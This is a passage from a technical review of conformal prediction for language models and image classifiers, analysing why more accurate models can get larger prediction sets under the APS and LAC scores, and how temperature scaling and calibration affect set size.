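The other families show the same pattern. The average set size for Meta's Llama-2 fell from 3.09 at 7 billion parameters to 2.56 at 13 billion and 2.16 at 70 billion, and the order was the same at every error rate Ye and colleagues tried, from 0.05 to 0.3. DeepSeek's average fell from 3.13 at 7 billion parameters to 2.15 at 67 billion. In commonsense inference, Yi-34B was far more accurate than Yi-6B (94.0% against 76.5%), but its sets were slightly larger (1.90 against 1.88). Removing the extra options reversed that difference as well.

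Five model families, including Falcon, came in several sizes. Comparing each model with the next size up in its family on the five tasks gives 40 comparisons. The larger model had larger prediction sets in five of them and smaller sets in 35. With the two options that are never right removed, leaving four, it had larger sets in one comparison and smaller sets in 39. Larger models in these families were therefore not generally less certain. The paper's weaker claim, that larger models "may" display greater uncertainty, is true of a few combinations of model and task, most of which depend on the two options that are never right.

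Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of size. Mixtral-8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters, but as a mixture of experts it uses only 12.9 billion of them for each token. Its accuracy was about the same as Qwen-14B's (73.7% against 74.0%), but its average set size was smaller (2.03 against 2.17). The benchmark was created because two models with the same accuracy can spread their remaining probability differently, and this pair is an example.

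### Instruction tuning

Comparing the same model before and after *instruction tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests, may give better evidence that accuracy and certainty do not always rise together. Ye and colleagues tested the tuned models both with the questions arranged as a chat and with exactly the same prompts as the original models.

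With the same prompts, tuning made Llama-2 more accurate at 7 and 13 billion parameters and less accurate at 70 billion, but its prediction sets grew at all three model sizes. Falcon and DeepSeek-7B also became more accurate and less certain. The larger DeepSeek model became more accurate without its sets growing. Yi became less accurate and less certain.

The models usually did worse in the chat format. Llama-2 and Yi lost accuracy at every model size, and their prediction sets grew. Both DeepSeek models became more accurate than the originals, but their prediction sets also grew.

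This pattern is more consistent than the one for size, and differences between companies can't explain it. It is less clear what the pattern means for certainty. Tuning may have raised the probability the models give to "I don't know", which would enlarge the sets without making the models worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ye and colleagues published four-option results only for the original models, so their figures can't show whether this happened.

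Adding solved examples to the prompt can also make a model more accurate but look less certain. With them, Yi-34B's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.5%, and its average set size grew from 1.88 to 1.93. Llama-2-70B improved on both measures, with accuracy rising from 63.6% to 72.2% and average set size falling from 2.72 to 2.16.

### Closed models and free text

Companies often withhold the raw scores of their commercial models. Ye and colleagues still added a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5 to the version of their paper published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They also added a test with free-text answers, and they describe both additions as approximations. The GPT comparison is also of little use for judging the effect of size, because OpenAI has not disclosed how large the two models are.

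The free-text test used TriviaQA, and every model's coverage was below 90%. One likely reason is that the models never produced some of the right answers, so small prediction sets in this test are not good evidence of certainty. Almost all of this benchmark's evidence on accuracy and certainty therefore comes from multiple choice.

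## Why can a more accurate model get larger prediction sets?

Two reasons have already come up. Sets can fill up with options that are never right, and models can overshoot the 90% coverage target by different amounts. The choice of nonconformity score matters even more. Ye and colleagues averaged the results of two scores: LAC, which uses only the candidate's own probability, and APS, which adds up all probabilities at least as large. Their appendix gives the results separately, and the four pairs behind the claim look quite different there:

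| Task | Model | Accuracy | LAC: set size (coverage) | APS: set size (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense inference | Qwen-14B | 91.0% | 1.01 (91.4%) | 3.03 (99.2%) |
| | Yi-6B | 76.5% | 1.53 (89.8%) | 2.22 (94.9%) |
| Question answering | Qwen-7B | 55.2% | 2.82 (90.5%) | 3.70 (95.0%) |
| | Llama-2-7B | 45.6% | 3.05 (90.4%) | 3.35 (92.3%) |
| Dialogue | InternLM-7B | 43.7% | 3.54 (90.6%) | 3.71 (90.2%) |
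| | MPT-7B | 24.4% | 3.62 (90.9%) | 3.55 (90.7%) |
| Summarisation | InternLM-7B | 34.4% | 4.43 (90.6%) | 4.51 (90.1%) |
| | Falcon-7B | 24.7% | 3.93 (90.6%) | 3.91 (90.8%) |

The more accurate model has the larger sets in all four pairs under APS, but only in the summarisation pair under LAC. Ye and colleagues do not compare the four pairs under the two scores, but they note that Qwen-14B has the smallest sets of all models on commonsense inference under LAC and only the sixth smallest under APS.

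The same split appears in the wider comparison. The appendix adds Google's Gemma-7B to the ten models compared earlier, for a total of 275 comparisons of two models on one task. The more accurate model had larger sets in 26 of them under LAC and in 56 under APS. If we count only pairs whose accuracies differ by at least five percentage points, the numbers are 10 and 36.

The dialogue pair is weak evidence either way because its set sizes differ by only 0.08 under LAC and 0.16 under APS. On summarisation, changing the prompt could shift set sizes by about as much.

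### Why APS gives confident right answers bad scores

A nonconformity score should be low when the right answer fits the model's output well. The plain version of APS does the reverse for questions the model gets right. If the right answer is also the top answer, its score is its probability, so a right answer with probability 0.999 gets a higher, and therefore worse, score than one with probability 0.90.

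Suppose an accurate model answers 18 of 19 calibration questions correctly, giving those answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.975, 0.98, 0.985, 0.988, 0.991, 0.993, 0.995, 0.997, 0.998, 0.999, 0.9995 and 0.9998. On the remaining question, it gives 0.94 to a wrong answer and 0.05 to the right one.

Under LAC, the 18 questions the model got right have scores from 0.0002 to 0.10, and the one it got wrong has by far the worst score, 0.95. Under APS, the 18 scores run from 0.90 to 0.9998, and the question the model got wrong has a score of 0.94 + 0.05 = 0.99. That is only the 11th lowest of the 19 scores, so APS treats eight questions the model got right as worse fits than the one it got wrong.

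With $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is 0.10 for LAC and 0.9995 for APS. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.015, 0.004 and 0.001 to the four options of a new question. LAC includes only options with a probability of at least 0.90, so its set has one option. The APS scores are 0.98, 0.995, 0.999 and 1. The first three are below the threshold, so APS returns three options even though the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the first.

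Romano and colleagues designed APS with a random term that largely prevents this. Romano and colleagues draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each question and count only that fraction of the candidate's own probability:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{y':\ \hat p(y'\mid x)\,>\,\hat p(y\mid x)}\hat p(y'\mid x)+u\,\hat p(y\mid x)$$

The random term lets the sets match their target coverage exactly. If the top answer has a true probability of 0.6 and the target is 50%, always returning that answer would give 60% coverage, which is too high. Returning an empty set one time in six lowers coverage to 5/6 × 0.6, or 50%.

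For a confident model, the term also spreads out the scores. A right answer with probability 0.99 can now score anywhere from 0 to 0.99, depending on $u$, so the threshold is no longer pressed against 1. In the example with 19 questions, it would typically be around 0.93. The table compares the methods on three new questions, the second being the one above. The third has probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05:

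| Top probability | LAC | Plain APS | Randomised APS, threshold 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 1 option | Empty | 1 option (93% of the time) or empty |
| 0.98 | 1 option | 3 options | 1 option (95% of the time) or empty |
| 0.60 | Empty | 3 options | 3 options (80% of the time) or 2 |

In this example, randomised APS returns few options when the model's confidence is high and more when it is low, as a measure of uncertainty should. Plain APS returns three options at both 0.98 and 0.60. Ye and colleagues' formula has no random term.

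### What happens to the empty sets

Plain APS returns an empty set for the question in the table on which the model is most confident, because even the top answer's score of 0.9999 is above the threshold. LAC also returns an empty set, but for the question on which the model is least confident.

Ye and colleagues add the model's top answer to every empty set, so coverage cannot fall below accuracy. In their published results for reading comprehension, Qwen-14B's LAC sets had an average size of 1.00 and a coverage of 91.57%, just above its accuracy of 91.52%. Without the added answers, coverage would have been about 90% and the average size below 1.

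Under APS, the repair raises coverage much more, because the empty sets occur on the questions that the model is most likely to get right. About 90% of Qwen-14B's sets on commonsense inference should have contained the right answer before the repair, and 99.2% did afterward. If ties played no role, about nine in ten of the original misses were questions that the model had answered correctly and with the greatest confidence.

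But the repair does not explain why the sets are large. It adds one option to at most about a tenth of Qwen-14B's sets, so it contributes no more than 0.1 to the average size of 3.03. The rest comes from a threshold so close to 1 that the other sets contain about 3.2 options each.

Weak models are rarely that confident, so their coverage stays near 90%. The difference is easiest to see on reading comprehension:

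| Model | Accuracy | LAC: set size (coverage) | APS: set size (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 91.5% | 1.00 (91.6%) | 2.47 (98.8%) |
| Qwen-7B | 83.9% | 1.21 (89.8%) | 3.10 (98.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 81.9% | 1.26 (89.5%) | 2.25 (96.3%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.8% | 2.20 (89.6%) | 2.58 (91.8%) |
| Falcon-7B | 25.0% | 3.59 (89.9%) | 3.60 (90.0%) |

On this task, LAC gives smaller sets to more accurate models, without exception across all eleven. APS gives Qwen-7B larger sets than Llama-2-7B, although Qwen-7B is 18 points more accurate. Much of that extra size only raises coverage above the target level.

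The same arithmetic helps explain two exceptions among larger models. On reading comprehension, Qwen-72B had larger sets than Qwen-14B (an average of 1.90 options against 1.74). Qwen-72B was right 91.9% of the time, so its top answers alone are enough for 90% coverage, and its LAC sets must have averaged close to one option. The average of 1.90 then implies APS sets of about 2.8 options, against 2.47 for Qwen-14B. The output that Ye and colleagues published with their code supports this. Qwen-72B's coverage averaged 95.8% over the two scores, which is possible only if APS coverage was close to 100%. On commonsense inference, Yi-34B had larger sets than Yi-6B, and that difference must also come from APS, since Yi-34B was right 94% of the time.

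One remedy would be to include the repair in the calibration. Since the top answer will always be in the set, its score can be set to zero. In the example with 19 questions, 18 scores would then be zero, the threshold would be zero, and every set would contain only the top answer. A model with 91% accuracy would get sets of one option and 91% coverage under both APS and LAC.

Sadinle and colleagues proposed the same kind of repair for LAC in 2016, under the name "filling with a baseline classifier". They also warned that it can hide ambiguous cases, because LAC tends to produce empty sets when no answer stands out. Their alternative lowers the cut-offs step by step until no set is empty, so an ambiguous case can get several answers. Plain APS mostly avoids this problem, since a question whose top answer has a probability above 0.9995 is hardly ambiguous.

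### Ties near certainty

Tied scores may also have raised coverage and set sizes. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a probability close enough to 1 becomes exactly 1. If more than a tenth of the calibration scores are exactly 1, the APS threshold is also 1, and every set contains all the options.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) saw a version of this in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* They made an image classifier extremely confident by dividing its raw scores by a number between 0.12 and 0.2. APS sets grew as the number got smaller, and coverage rose above the target. They traced the problem to limited numerical precision.

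This can't be the whole explanation for Qwen-14B. Its average set size of 3.03 covers three prompts, and at most one of them could have produced sets of six options on every question, because two would have raised the average to at least 4.3. Smaller groups of scores could also have tied below 1, but the published averages don't show how much these ties contributed.

### The same inversions in image classifiers

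If plain APS were the only culprit, randomised APS should not put models in the wrong order. It does, at least with many classes. Dabah and Tirer compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) tested nine on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*. Both studies used randomised APS with a 90% target. The last column gives the results of RAPS, a modified version of APS:

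| Images | Network | Accuracy | LAC set size | APS set size | RAPS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 80.9% | 1.62 | 5.31 | 2.88 |
| | DenseNet121 | 76.1% | 2.13 | 4.26 | 2.98 |
| ImageNet | ResNeXt101 | 79.3% | Not tested | 19.7 | 2.00 |
| | ResNet18 | 69.8% | Not tested | 16.2 | 4.43 |

In both pairs, the more accurate network has larger sets under APS and smaller ones under RAPS. On CIFAR-100, it also has smaller sets under LAC. Coverage was within about 0.1 percentage points of 90% in every case, so unequal coverage doesn't explain the differences in set size.

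Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute large prediction sets to the long tail of unlikely classes. Networks estimate the tiny probabilities of these classes poorly, and their order is mostly random. When the right answer is in the tail, APS has to include many other classes before reaching it, and calibration then raises the threshold for every image.

RAPS, short for *regularized adaptive prediction sets*, adds a penalty for a low rank. With $r$ as the candidate's rank by probability, the score becomes

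$$s_{\mathrm{RAPS}}(x,y)=s_{\mathrm{APS}}(x,y)+\lambda\,\max(0,\ r-k_{\mathrm{reg}}).$$

The first $k_{\mathrm{reg}}$ candidates get no penalty, and each further place in the ranking adds $\lambda$ to the score. In the example with 19 questions, suppose we add this penalty to plain APS, with $\lambda=0.1$ and $k_{\mathrm{reg}}=1$. The score for the question the model got wrong rises from 0.99 to 1.09, so it is now the highest, as it should be. The threshold becomes 0.9998. The new question with a top probability of 0.98 now gets one option, because the second option's score of 0.995 + 0.1 is above the threshold. The question with a top probability of 0.60 gets two.

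This noise probably matters less in multiple choice than on ImageNet, because a list of six options has hardly any tail. But the image results show that a more accurate model can have larger APS sets even when empty sets are not repaired and every option is sometimes right.

### The inversion that remains under LAC

On summarisation, InternLM-7B was almost ten points more accurate than Falcon-7B, but its prediction sets were larger under both scores, at nearly the same coverage. Neither plain APS nor the repair can explain this.

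The likely explanation is again the probability that InternLM-7B gave to "I don't know" and "None of the above". Suppose a model gives the four summaries 0.30, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.10, "I don't know" 0.17 and "None of the above" 0.13. With a cut-off of 0.11, the set has five members: three summaries and the other two options, which can never be right. Those two options don't lower the model's accuracy, because its top answer is still one of the summaries.

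Calibration cannot correct for this. The probability cut-off depends only on the scores of the right answers, and a right answer with a low probability lowers it for all six options. If a model gives a sizeable share of its probability to the two extra options, less is left for the right answer, so the cut-off falls and the extra options are more likely to enter the prediction set.

When the extra options are removed, the more accurate model has smaller prediction sets, but only slightly. Both models' sets still average more than the 3.6 options that would be enough without any model. The two models can hardly tell the summaries apart, so we can learn little from comparing them about how accuracy relates to certainty.

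### Is averaging the two scores a good idea?

Ye and colleagues averaged LAC and APS to reduce the influence of either score on the results. They consider this essential because the two can rank the models very differently.

The split results suggest that the two scores do not measure the same quantity with independent errors, as they would need to for averaging to help. Qwen-14B's published set size of 2.02 on commonsense inference is the average of 1.01 and 3.03, and neither score gives sets of about that size. The 1.01 means that the top answer alone was enough to reach the target. The 3.03 is high largely because plain APS sets its threshold by the model's most confident right answers. The average hides both facts. It also makes coverage look moderate, at 95.3%, when it was 91.4% under one score and 99.2% under the other.

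However, LAC set sizes stop reflecting a model's certainty once its accuracy exceeds the coverage target. In the example with 19 questions, the repaired LAC sets have one option whether the top probability is 0.9999 or 0.60. Sadinle and colleagues read empty sets as a sign that the user may be able to use a higher coverage target. In this example, raising the target makes set size reflect certainty again. With $\alpha=0.05$, the LAC threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.95, so the question at 0.98 still gets one option, but the question at 0.60 gets all four.

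### The case for APS on hard questions

Romano and colleagues tested their objection to a single probability cut-off on simulated data with ten classes. To measure coverage on hard cases, they used one part of the test data to find the slice with the lowest coverage, considering only slices that held at least a tenth of the cases. They then measured coverage for that slice in the rest of the test data. On this measure, a single cut-off fell clearly short of 90%, even with the true probabilities. Randomised APS reached 90% with the true probabilities and came close with estimated ones. With the true probabilities, its sets were slightly larger than those from a single cut-off.

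Ye and colleagues' own data contain some support for APS too. They grouped InternLM-7B's exam-style questions by the size of the prediction set and counted how often the model's top answer was right:

| Options in the set | Top answer right, LAC | Top answer right, APS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 40.6% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 40.1% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 13.4% | No such sets |

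A single-option set contains the right answer exactly when the model's top answer is right. LAC's single-option sets therefore had a coverage of only 80%, ten points below the target, and a user who treated them as near-certain would be wrong one time in five. APS's single-option sets had a coverage of 93%. Part of this advantage may come from the repaired sets, which contain the model's most confident answers, but APS also produced larger sets on average (3.74 options against 3.23 for LAC).

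APS can also err in the other direction, giving the hardest images very large sets and more coverage than they need. On ImageNet, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that randomised APS sets with at most one label had 88% coverage, while those with more than 100 labels had 97%. A light penalty on low-ranked labels ($\lambda=0.001$) evened out the coverage. Sets of more than 100 labels became much rarer, and their coverage fell to 90%.

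## How do accuracy, calibrated confidence and set size relate?

The choice of nonconformity score can reverse which of two models has the smaller prediction sets. But even with the best possible score, a model's set size does not follow from its accuracy and calibration. Take three made-up models that answer four-option questions. Each is right 60% of the time and perfectly calibrated, meaning that every probability it gives, and not just the highest, matches how often that option is right:

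| Model | Probabilities | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Smallest average set, 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 for one option, 0.133 for each of the others | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 3.25 |
| 2 | On half the questions, 0.95 for one option and 0.017 for each of the others; on the other half, 0.25 for all four | 60% | 0 | 0.86 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.79 |

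Ranking the options from all questions together and adding the most probable first gives the smallest sets. Including Model 1's top answer to every question gives 60% coverage. Each further option per question adds 13.3 percentage points, so reaching 90% takes an average of 2.25 more options per question.

On the half where Model 2 is confident, its top answer alone gives 95% coverage. The other half then needs 85% coverage for the total to reach 90%. Each option adds 25 points of coverage there, so reaching 85% takes an average of 3.4 options, and the average set size over both halves is 2.2. Model 2 has smaller sets than Model 1 because its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

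Discrimination only partly explains set size, because AUROC depends only on the top answer's confidence, whereas set size also depends on how the model ranks the other options. Model 3 has the same confidence on every question, so its AUROC is no better than chance, but its sets are the smallest because it narrows each question down to two options.

(These averages assume that ties are broken at random. Plain LAC includes either all tied options or none, which gives averages of 4, 2.5 and 2.)

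A more accurate model can therefore have larger sets even without the APS artefact. A calibrated model that always gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.43, 0.01 and 0.01 is right 55% of the time, but its sets contain 1.81 options on average, fewer than those of Model 1 or Model 2, which are both 60% accurate.

Calibration can also change while set size stays the same. Suppose Model 1 gave its top answer a probability of 0.90 on every question but was still right 60% of the time. Its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.30, but its sets would not change because conformal prediction would adjust the threshold.

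### Reference points for set size

An average set size of 2.5 options is hard to interpret without a reference point. One is the average size that random sets need for coverage $1-\alpha$, which is $(1-\alpha)K$ with $K$ options. For 90% coverage, that is 3.6 of four options or 4.5 of five. Dividing set size by the number of options makes it easier to compare benchmarks with different numbers of options.

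A model with at least 90% accuracy needs only its top answer for 90% coverage. Dabah and Tirer prove a related result about temperature scaling, the usual fix for overconfidence. If every set includes the top answer, changing the temperature can affect coverage only through the cases the model gets wrong, and a very accurate model has few of these. This fits their results for CIFAR-10, where both networks were over 94% accurate and temperature scaling hardly changed the set sizes.

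For models below 90% accuracy, we can calculate how large the sets would be if accuracy were the only useful information. Always include the top answer, which is right with probability $a$, and add each of the other options at random with the same probability. To reach the target coverage, this takes an average of

$$1+(K-1)\,\frac{1-\alpha-a}{1-a}$$

options. With $a=0.6$, $K=4$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the result is 3.25, the same as for Model 1. Sets smaller than this show that the probabilities contain useful information beyond the choice of top answer. Sets larger than this mean that the method did worse than filling up the set at random.

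### Better calibration, larger APS sets

If accuracy stays fixed and calibration improves, one might expect smaller prediction sets. Experiments on image classifiers found the opposite for APS. Dabah and Tirer calibrated each network by temperature scaling and then ran conformal prediction with a 90% target. This left accuracy unchanged. In the table, the class gap is the average distance from 90% coverage in the 5% of classes where it was largest:

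| Images | Network | Temperature | LAC set size | APS set size | Class gap under APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 to 1.92 | 6.34 to 11.1 | 16.0 to 13.8 points |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 2.73 to 2.76 | 9.6 to 11.3 | 15.7 to 14.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 to 1.57 | 5.31 to 9.14 | 12.6 to 9.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13 to 2.06 | 4.26 to 6.51 | 9.5 to 7.8 points |
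| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 to 0.91 | 1.04 to 1.13 | 5.0 to 2.4 points |

For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, the average APS set grew from 5.31 to 9.14 labels, while the average LAC set stayed near 1.6. About a third of the images got larger APS sets, so the increase did not come from a few extreme images. Half kept the same set size, and a small minority got smaller sets.

The one benefit of the larger APS sets was that coverage became more even across classes, while total coverage stayed at 90%. The evenness of LAC's coverage did not clearly change.

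Temperature scaling can sometimes affect LAC too. With a 95% coverage target, LAC's average set size for ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 fell from 3.97 to 2.21 labels after scaling.

Xi and colleagues found the same pattern with other ways of improving calibration. They applied six methods to a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, including two that change how the network is trained. Accuracy stayed at 77% or 78%. ECE fell from 8.8% to between 3.0% and 4.4%, but the average APS set grew from 4.9 labels to between 6.7 and 12.5. The method with the lowest ECE, which trains the network on blends of two images, had the largest sets. They also tested LAC on three other networks and found no clear relationship.

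### Why flatter probabilities can enlarge the sets

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which lowers the APS score of every candidate except the last, whose score is always 1. The threshold is one of these scores, so it falls too. A set grows only if the scores of candidates just above the threshold fall further than the threshold does.

Suppose the threshold comes from a calibration case with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, where the third option is right. The plain APS score for that case is 0.90, so the threshold is 0.90. A new case has probabilities of 0.85, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03. Its set contains only the first option, which scores 0.85, because the second scores 0.93.

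At a temperature of 2, the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.84, if the same calibration case still sets it. The second option's score drops further, from 0.93 to 0.76, so the set now has two members. The probabilities for the calibration case were already fairly flat, so the higher temperature changed them less than it changed the more concentrated probabilities for the new case.

Dabah and Tirer's explanation for the larger sets is that the cases that set the threshold tend to be hard, with no dominant option, while most new cases are easier. Their 2024 analysis also assumes that the same calibration case sets the threshold at both temperatures, and it covers only small changes in the probabilities. It shows why larger sets are likely but does not prove that they must occur.

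Xi and colleagues approach the question from the other side, by lowering the temperature from $t_0$ to $t$. They prove that a candidate's plain APS score then rises or stays the same. Let $\epsilon(k,t)$ be the rise for class $k$. Under two assumptions, they derive a limit on the average set size:

$$E\,|C_t(X)|\ \le\ K-\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_1\,[2\,\epsilon(k,t)]^{\gamma}$$

Here $c_1$ and $\gamma$ are constants between 0 and 1. The first assumption is that each class's scores are spread smoothly, without gaps or spikes. The second is that the cumulative distributions of the scores at the two temperatures differ by at least a fixed amount everywhere. This cannot literally hold at the ends of the range, where the two distributions are both 0 or both 1.

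Xi and colleagues conclude that lower temperatures give smaller sets on average. Their theorem proves only that an upper bound on the average size falls with the temperature, and the actual size could rise or fall beneath that bound. The experimental evidence is better. With VGG16, an older image network, lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 reduced the average APS set on ImageNet from about 20 labels to 5.

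This pattern doesn't hold at every temperature. Dabah and Tirer (2025) tested a wider range for the published version of *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*. As temperature rose, APS sets grew and then shrank, while the class gap shrank and then grew.

The decline is plausible because at a very high temperature, all $K$ labels have nearly the same probability, so the APS score of the label ranked $r$ is close to $r/K$ and every image gets about the same number of labels. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, the right label was among the top five 95.4% of the time, so five labels per image would be more than enough for 90% coverage, compared with an average of 9.14 at the calibrated temperature.

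*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes a surprising lack of theoretical work on temperature scaling and lists Dabah and Tirer's study among the few exceptions.

### Choosing a temperature for small sets

A model's temperature affects its APS sets, so one can also choose the temperature to make them small. Xi and colleagues developed a method for this called *conformal temperature scaling*. It looks for the temperature at which the right answers' scores are closest to the threshold, using data kept separate from the final calibration.

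On ImageNet, the chosen temperatures were all below 1, which makes probabilities more extreme. For ViT-B-16, a temperature of about 0.5 reduced the average APS set from 14.6 labels to 2.3, with coverage still at 90%. On a task of assigning topics to encyclopedia entries, the method also reduced the average set for GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model with an added classification layer, from 3.2 labels to 2.2.

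These reductions did not make any top answer more accurate, because the network still ranked the labels for every image in the same order. Changing one number that scales its probabilities made it look about six times more certain. Average APS set size therefore depends on this scaling as well as on the model, and comparing set sizes isolates the effect of the model only if the scaling is fixed.

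Dabah and Tirer recommend using two temperatures in parallel, one to give the user calibrated confidence and another to balance set size against even coverage across classes.

### A test on medical questions in English and Arabic

The image experiments involve up to 1,000 labels, far more than a multiple-choice question has. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) provides a closer test. It covers two open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, an Arabic-focused model built on Llama 2. The models answered 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA, with four options each, and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench, with four to six options each.

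In each of 100 random splits, Mariya used a quarter of the questions to fit the temperature, another quarter to set the LAC threshold and the rest for testing. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings, with or without temperature scaling. These are the results for a 90% target, with the size expected from accuracy alone calculated from the formula above:

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, raw to scaled | AUROC | Size from accuracy alone | LAC set size, raw to scaled |
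|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.388 to 0.068 | 0.73 | 3.32 | 2.51 to 2.51 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.487 to 0.035 | 0.65 | 3.63 | 3.25 to 3.26 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.244 to 0.042 | 0.60 | 3.52 | 3.36 to 3.44 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.308 to 0.042 | 0.58 | 3.73 | 3.63 to 3.68 |

Scaling with a single temperature removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error but changed the average set size by at most 0.08 options. The changes in set size were no larger at coverage targets of 80% and 95%.

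Comparing the two models also shows that calibration has little to do with set size. On the English questions, Qwen had a higher ECE than Jais both before and after scaling, yet its sets were much smaller.

Set size followed accuracy, as Mariya points out, but it also followed AUROC. The four settings rank in the same order on both measures, so the ranking alone can't separate their influences. However, Qwen's English sets were 0.8 options smaller than its accuracy alone would suggest, while the scaled Jais sets were smaller by less than 0.1. This means the probabilities added useful information beyond the top answers for Qwen, but very little for Jais.

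The same difference appears when the models answer only the 20% of questions on which they are most confident. Qwen's error rate on the English questions fell from 43.9% to 9.8%, while Jais's error rate on the Arabic questions fell only from 69.2% to 54.3%.

Jais, a real model, behaves much like Model 1 on Arabic. After temperature scaling, its confidence was roughly 0.27 or 0.33 on 98% of the test questions. Its ECE was low because its confidence was almost equally low on every question and about matched its accuracy. Mariya therefore recommends reporting discrimination and set size alongside ECE.

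### Why the LAC sets barely changed

LAC compares each option's probability with one cut-off, so its sets depend only on the order of those probabilities across all questions. On two-option questions, changing the temperature doesn't change this order, so the sets stay the same.

With more than two options per question, changing the temperature can reverse the ranking of options from different questions. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.50 on one question, with the rest spread evenly over three others. On another question, the probabilities are 0.48, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the 0.50 becomes 0.37, while each 0.48 becomes 0.42. A cut-off that admitted only the 0.50 option before the change could, once recalculated, admit only the two 0.48 options. In Mariya's data, such swaps had little effect on the average.

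Scaling did affect individual sets. For Qwen on English, the share of sets with one option fell from 30% to 23%, and the share with all four fell from 33% to 25%. These changes cancelled out, so the average size stayed at 2.51. Single-option sets contained the right answer somewhat more often, 86.7% of the time compared with 83.8% before scaling. On Arabic, the figure rose from 70.8% to 78.1%, still well below the 90% target. Calibration can therefore matter to someone who acts on single-option sets, even if the average set size does not change.

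The study is small, and both models are old by late 2026 standards. Each ran at reduced numerical precision with one prompt. Jais was also biased toward option C, which it chose on 60% of the Arabic questions. Changing how the answer letters were scored halved that share but didn't make the model's confidence much more useful. The two benchmarks differ in subject and level, so the results can't show whether either model is less certain because a question is in Arabic.

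### What set size can show about calibration

Conformal prediction reaches its target coverage whether or not the model is calibrated, so coverage cannot be used to test calibration. Average set size is not a much better test, because when calibration improves, LAC sets can stay the same and APS sets can grow. Small sets are therefore no evidence that answers given a probability of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

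ECE, in turn, checks only the top probability. Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, distinguish this from full calibration, which requires every probability to be right:

$$P\bigl(Y=k\mid \hat p(X)=q\bigr)=q_k\quad\text{for every option }k$$

If a model is fully calibrated, then among all questions where it gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, those options are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A model can have an ECE of zero and still give the second and third options the wrong probabilities, which affects its prediction sets. Even full calibration doesn't guarantee small sets. If four options are each right equally often, a model that always gives each one 0.25 is fully calibrated but doesn't help choose among them.

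One can test calibration with sets built *without* the conformal step. Kazantsev and colleagues add options, starting with the most probable, until their stated probabilities total at least $1-\alpha$, then check how often these sets contain the right answer. The version of Model 1 that always gives its top answer a probability of 0.90 would fail this test, because its unadjusted 90% sets would contain only that answer and have 60% coverage. Conformal prediction would raise coverage to 90% by adding options, but this would also hide the overconfidence that the unadjusted sets reveal.

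Kazantsev and colleagues also use conformal sets to correct the model's probabilities. For each question, they choose a temperature at which the probabilities of the options in the conformal set sum to $1-\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, the set is {A, B}, and the model gives the four options 0.70, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01. A and B total 0.98, and a temperature of about 1.75 lowers this to 0.90. In tests on image classifiers, particularly with many classes, the method improved both ECE and their own measure of calibration.

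The corrected total is still not the true probability for that particular question, because ordinary conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage. A and B may together have a 99% chance of containing the right answer on one question and a 70% chance on another. If conformal sets had exact coverage for each individual input, one could calculate every option's probability from them. For example, if {A} had 60% coverage on a given question and {A, B} had 90%, B's probability would be 30%.

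## Do later tests find larger models less certain?

In most later tests that use LAC, larger models are more certain than smaller ones in the same family, as shown by their smaller prediction sets. With APS, the result varies by dataset. The clearest evidence comes from *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text, because two groups have repeated the 2024 text benchmark's design on them.

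### Two tests with images

Kostumov and colleagues (2024) tested 20 vision-language models on five collections of multiple-choice questions about pictures and diagrams. They kept the 90% coverage target, the average of LAC and APS, and the two extra options, "I don't know" and "None of the above". They concluded that a more accurate model can be less certain, but that uncertainty falls as the language model inside the system grows.

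The main comparison covers ten models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. In 15 of the 45 possible pairs, the more accurate model had the larger average set. That is a much higher share than in the text benchmark (six of 136), but these ten models were also much closer in accuracy, from 62.7% to 72.9%. Seven of the 15 pairs involve Monkey-Chat, which had the second-highest accuracy but also the second-largest average set.

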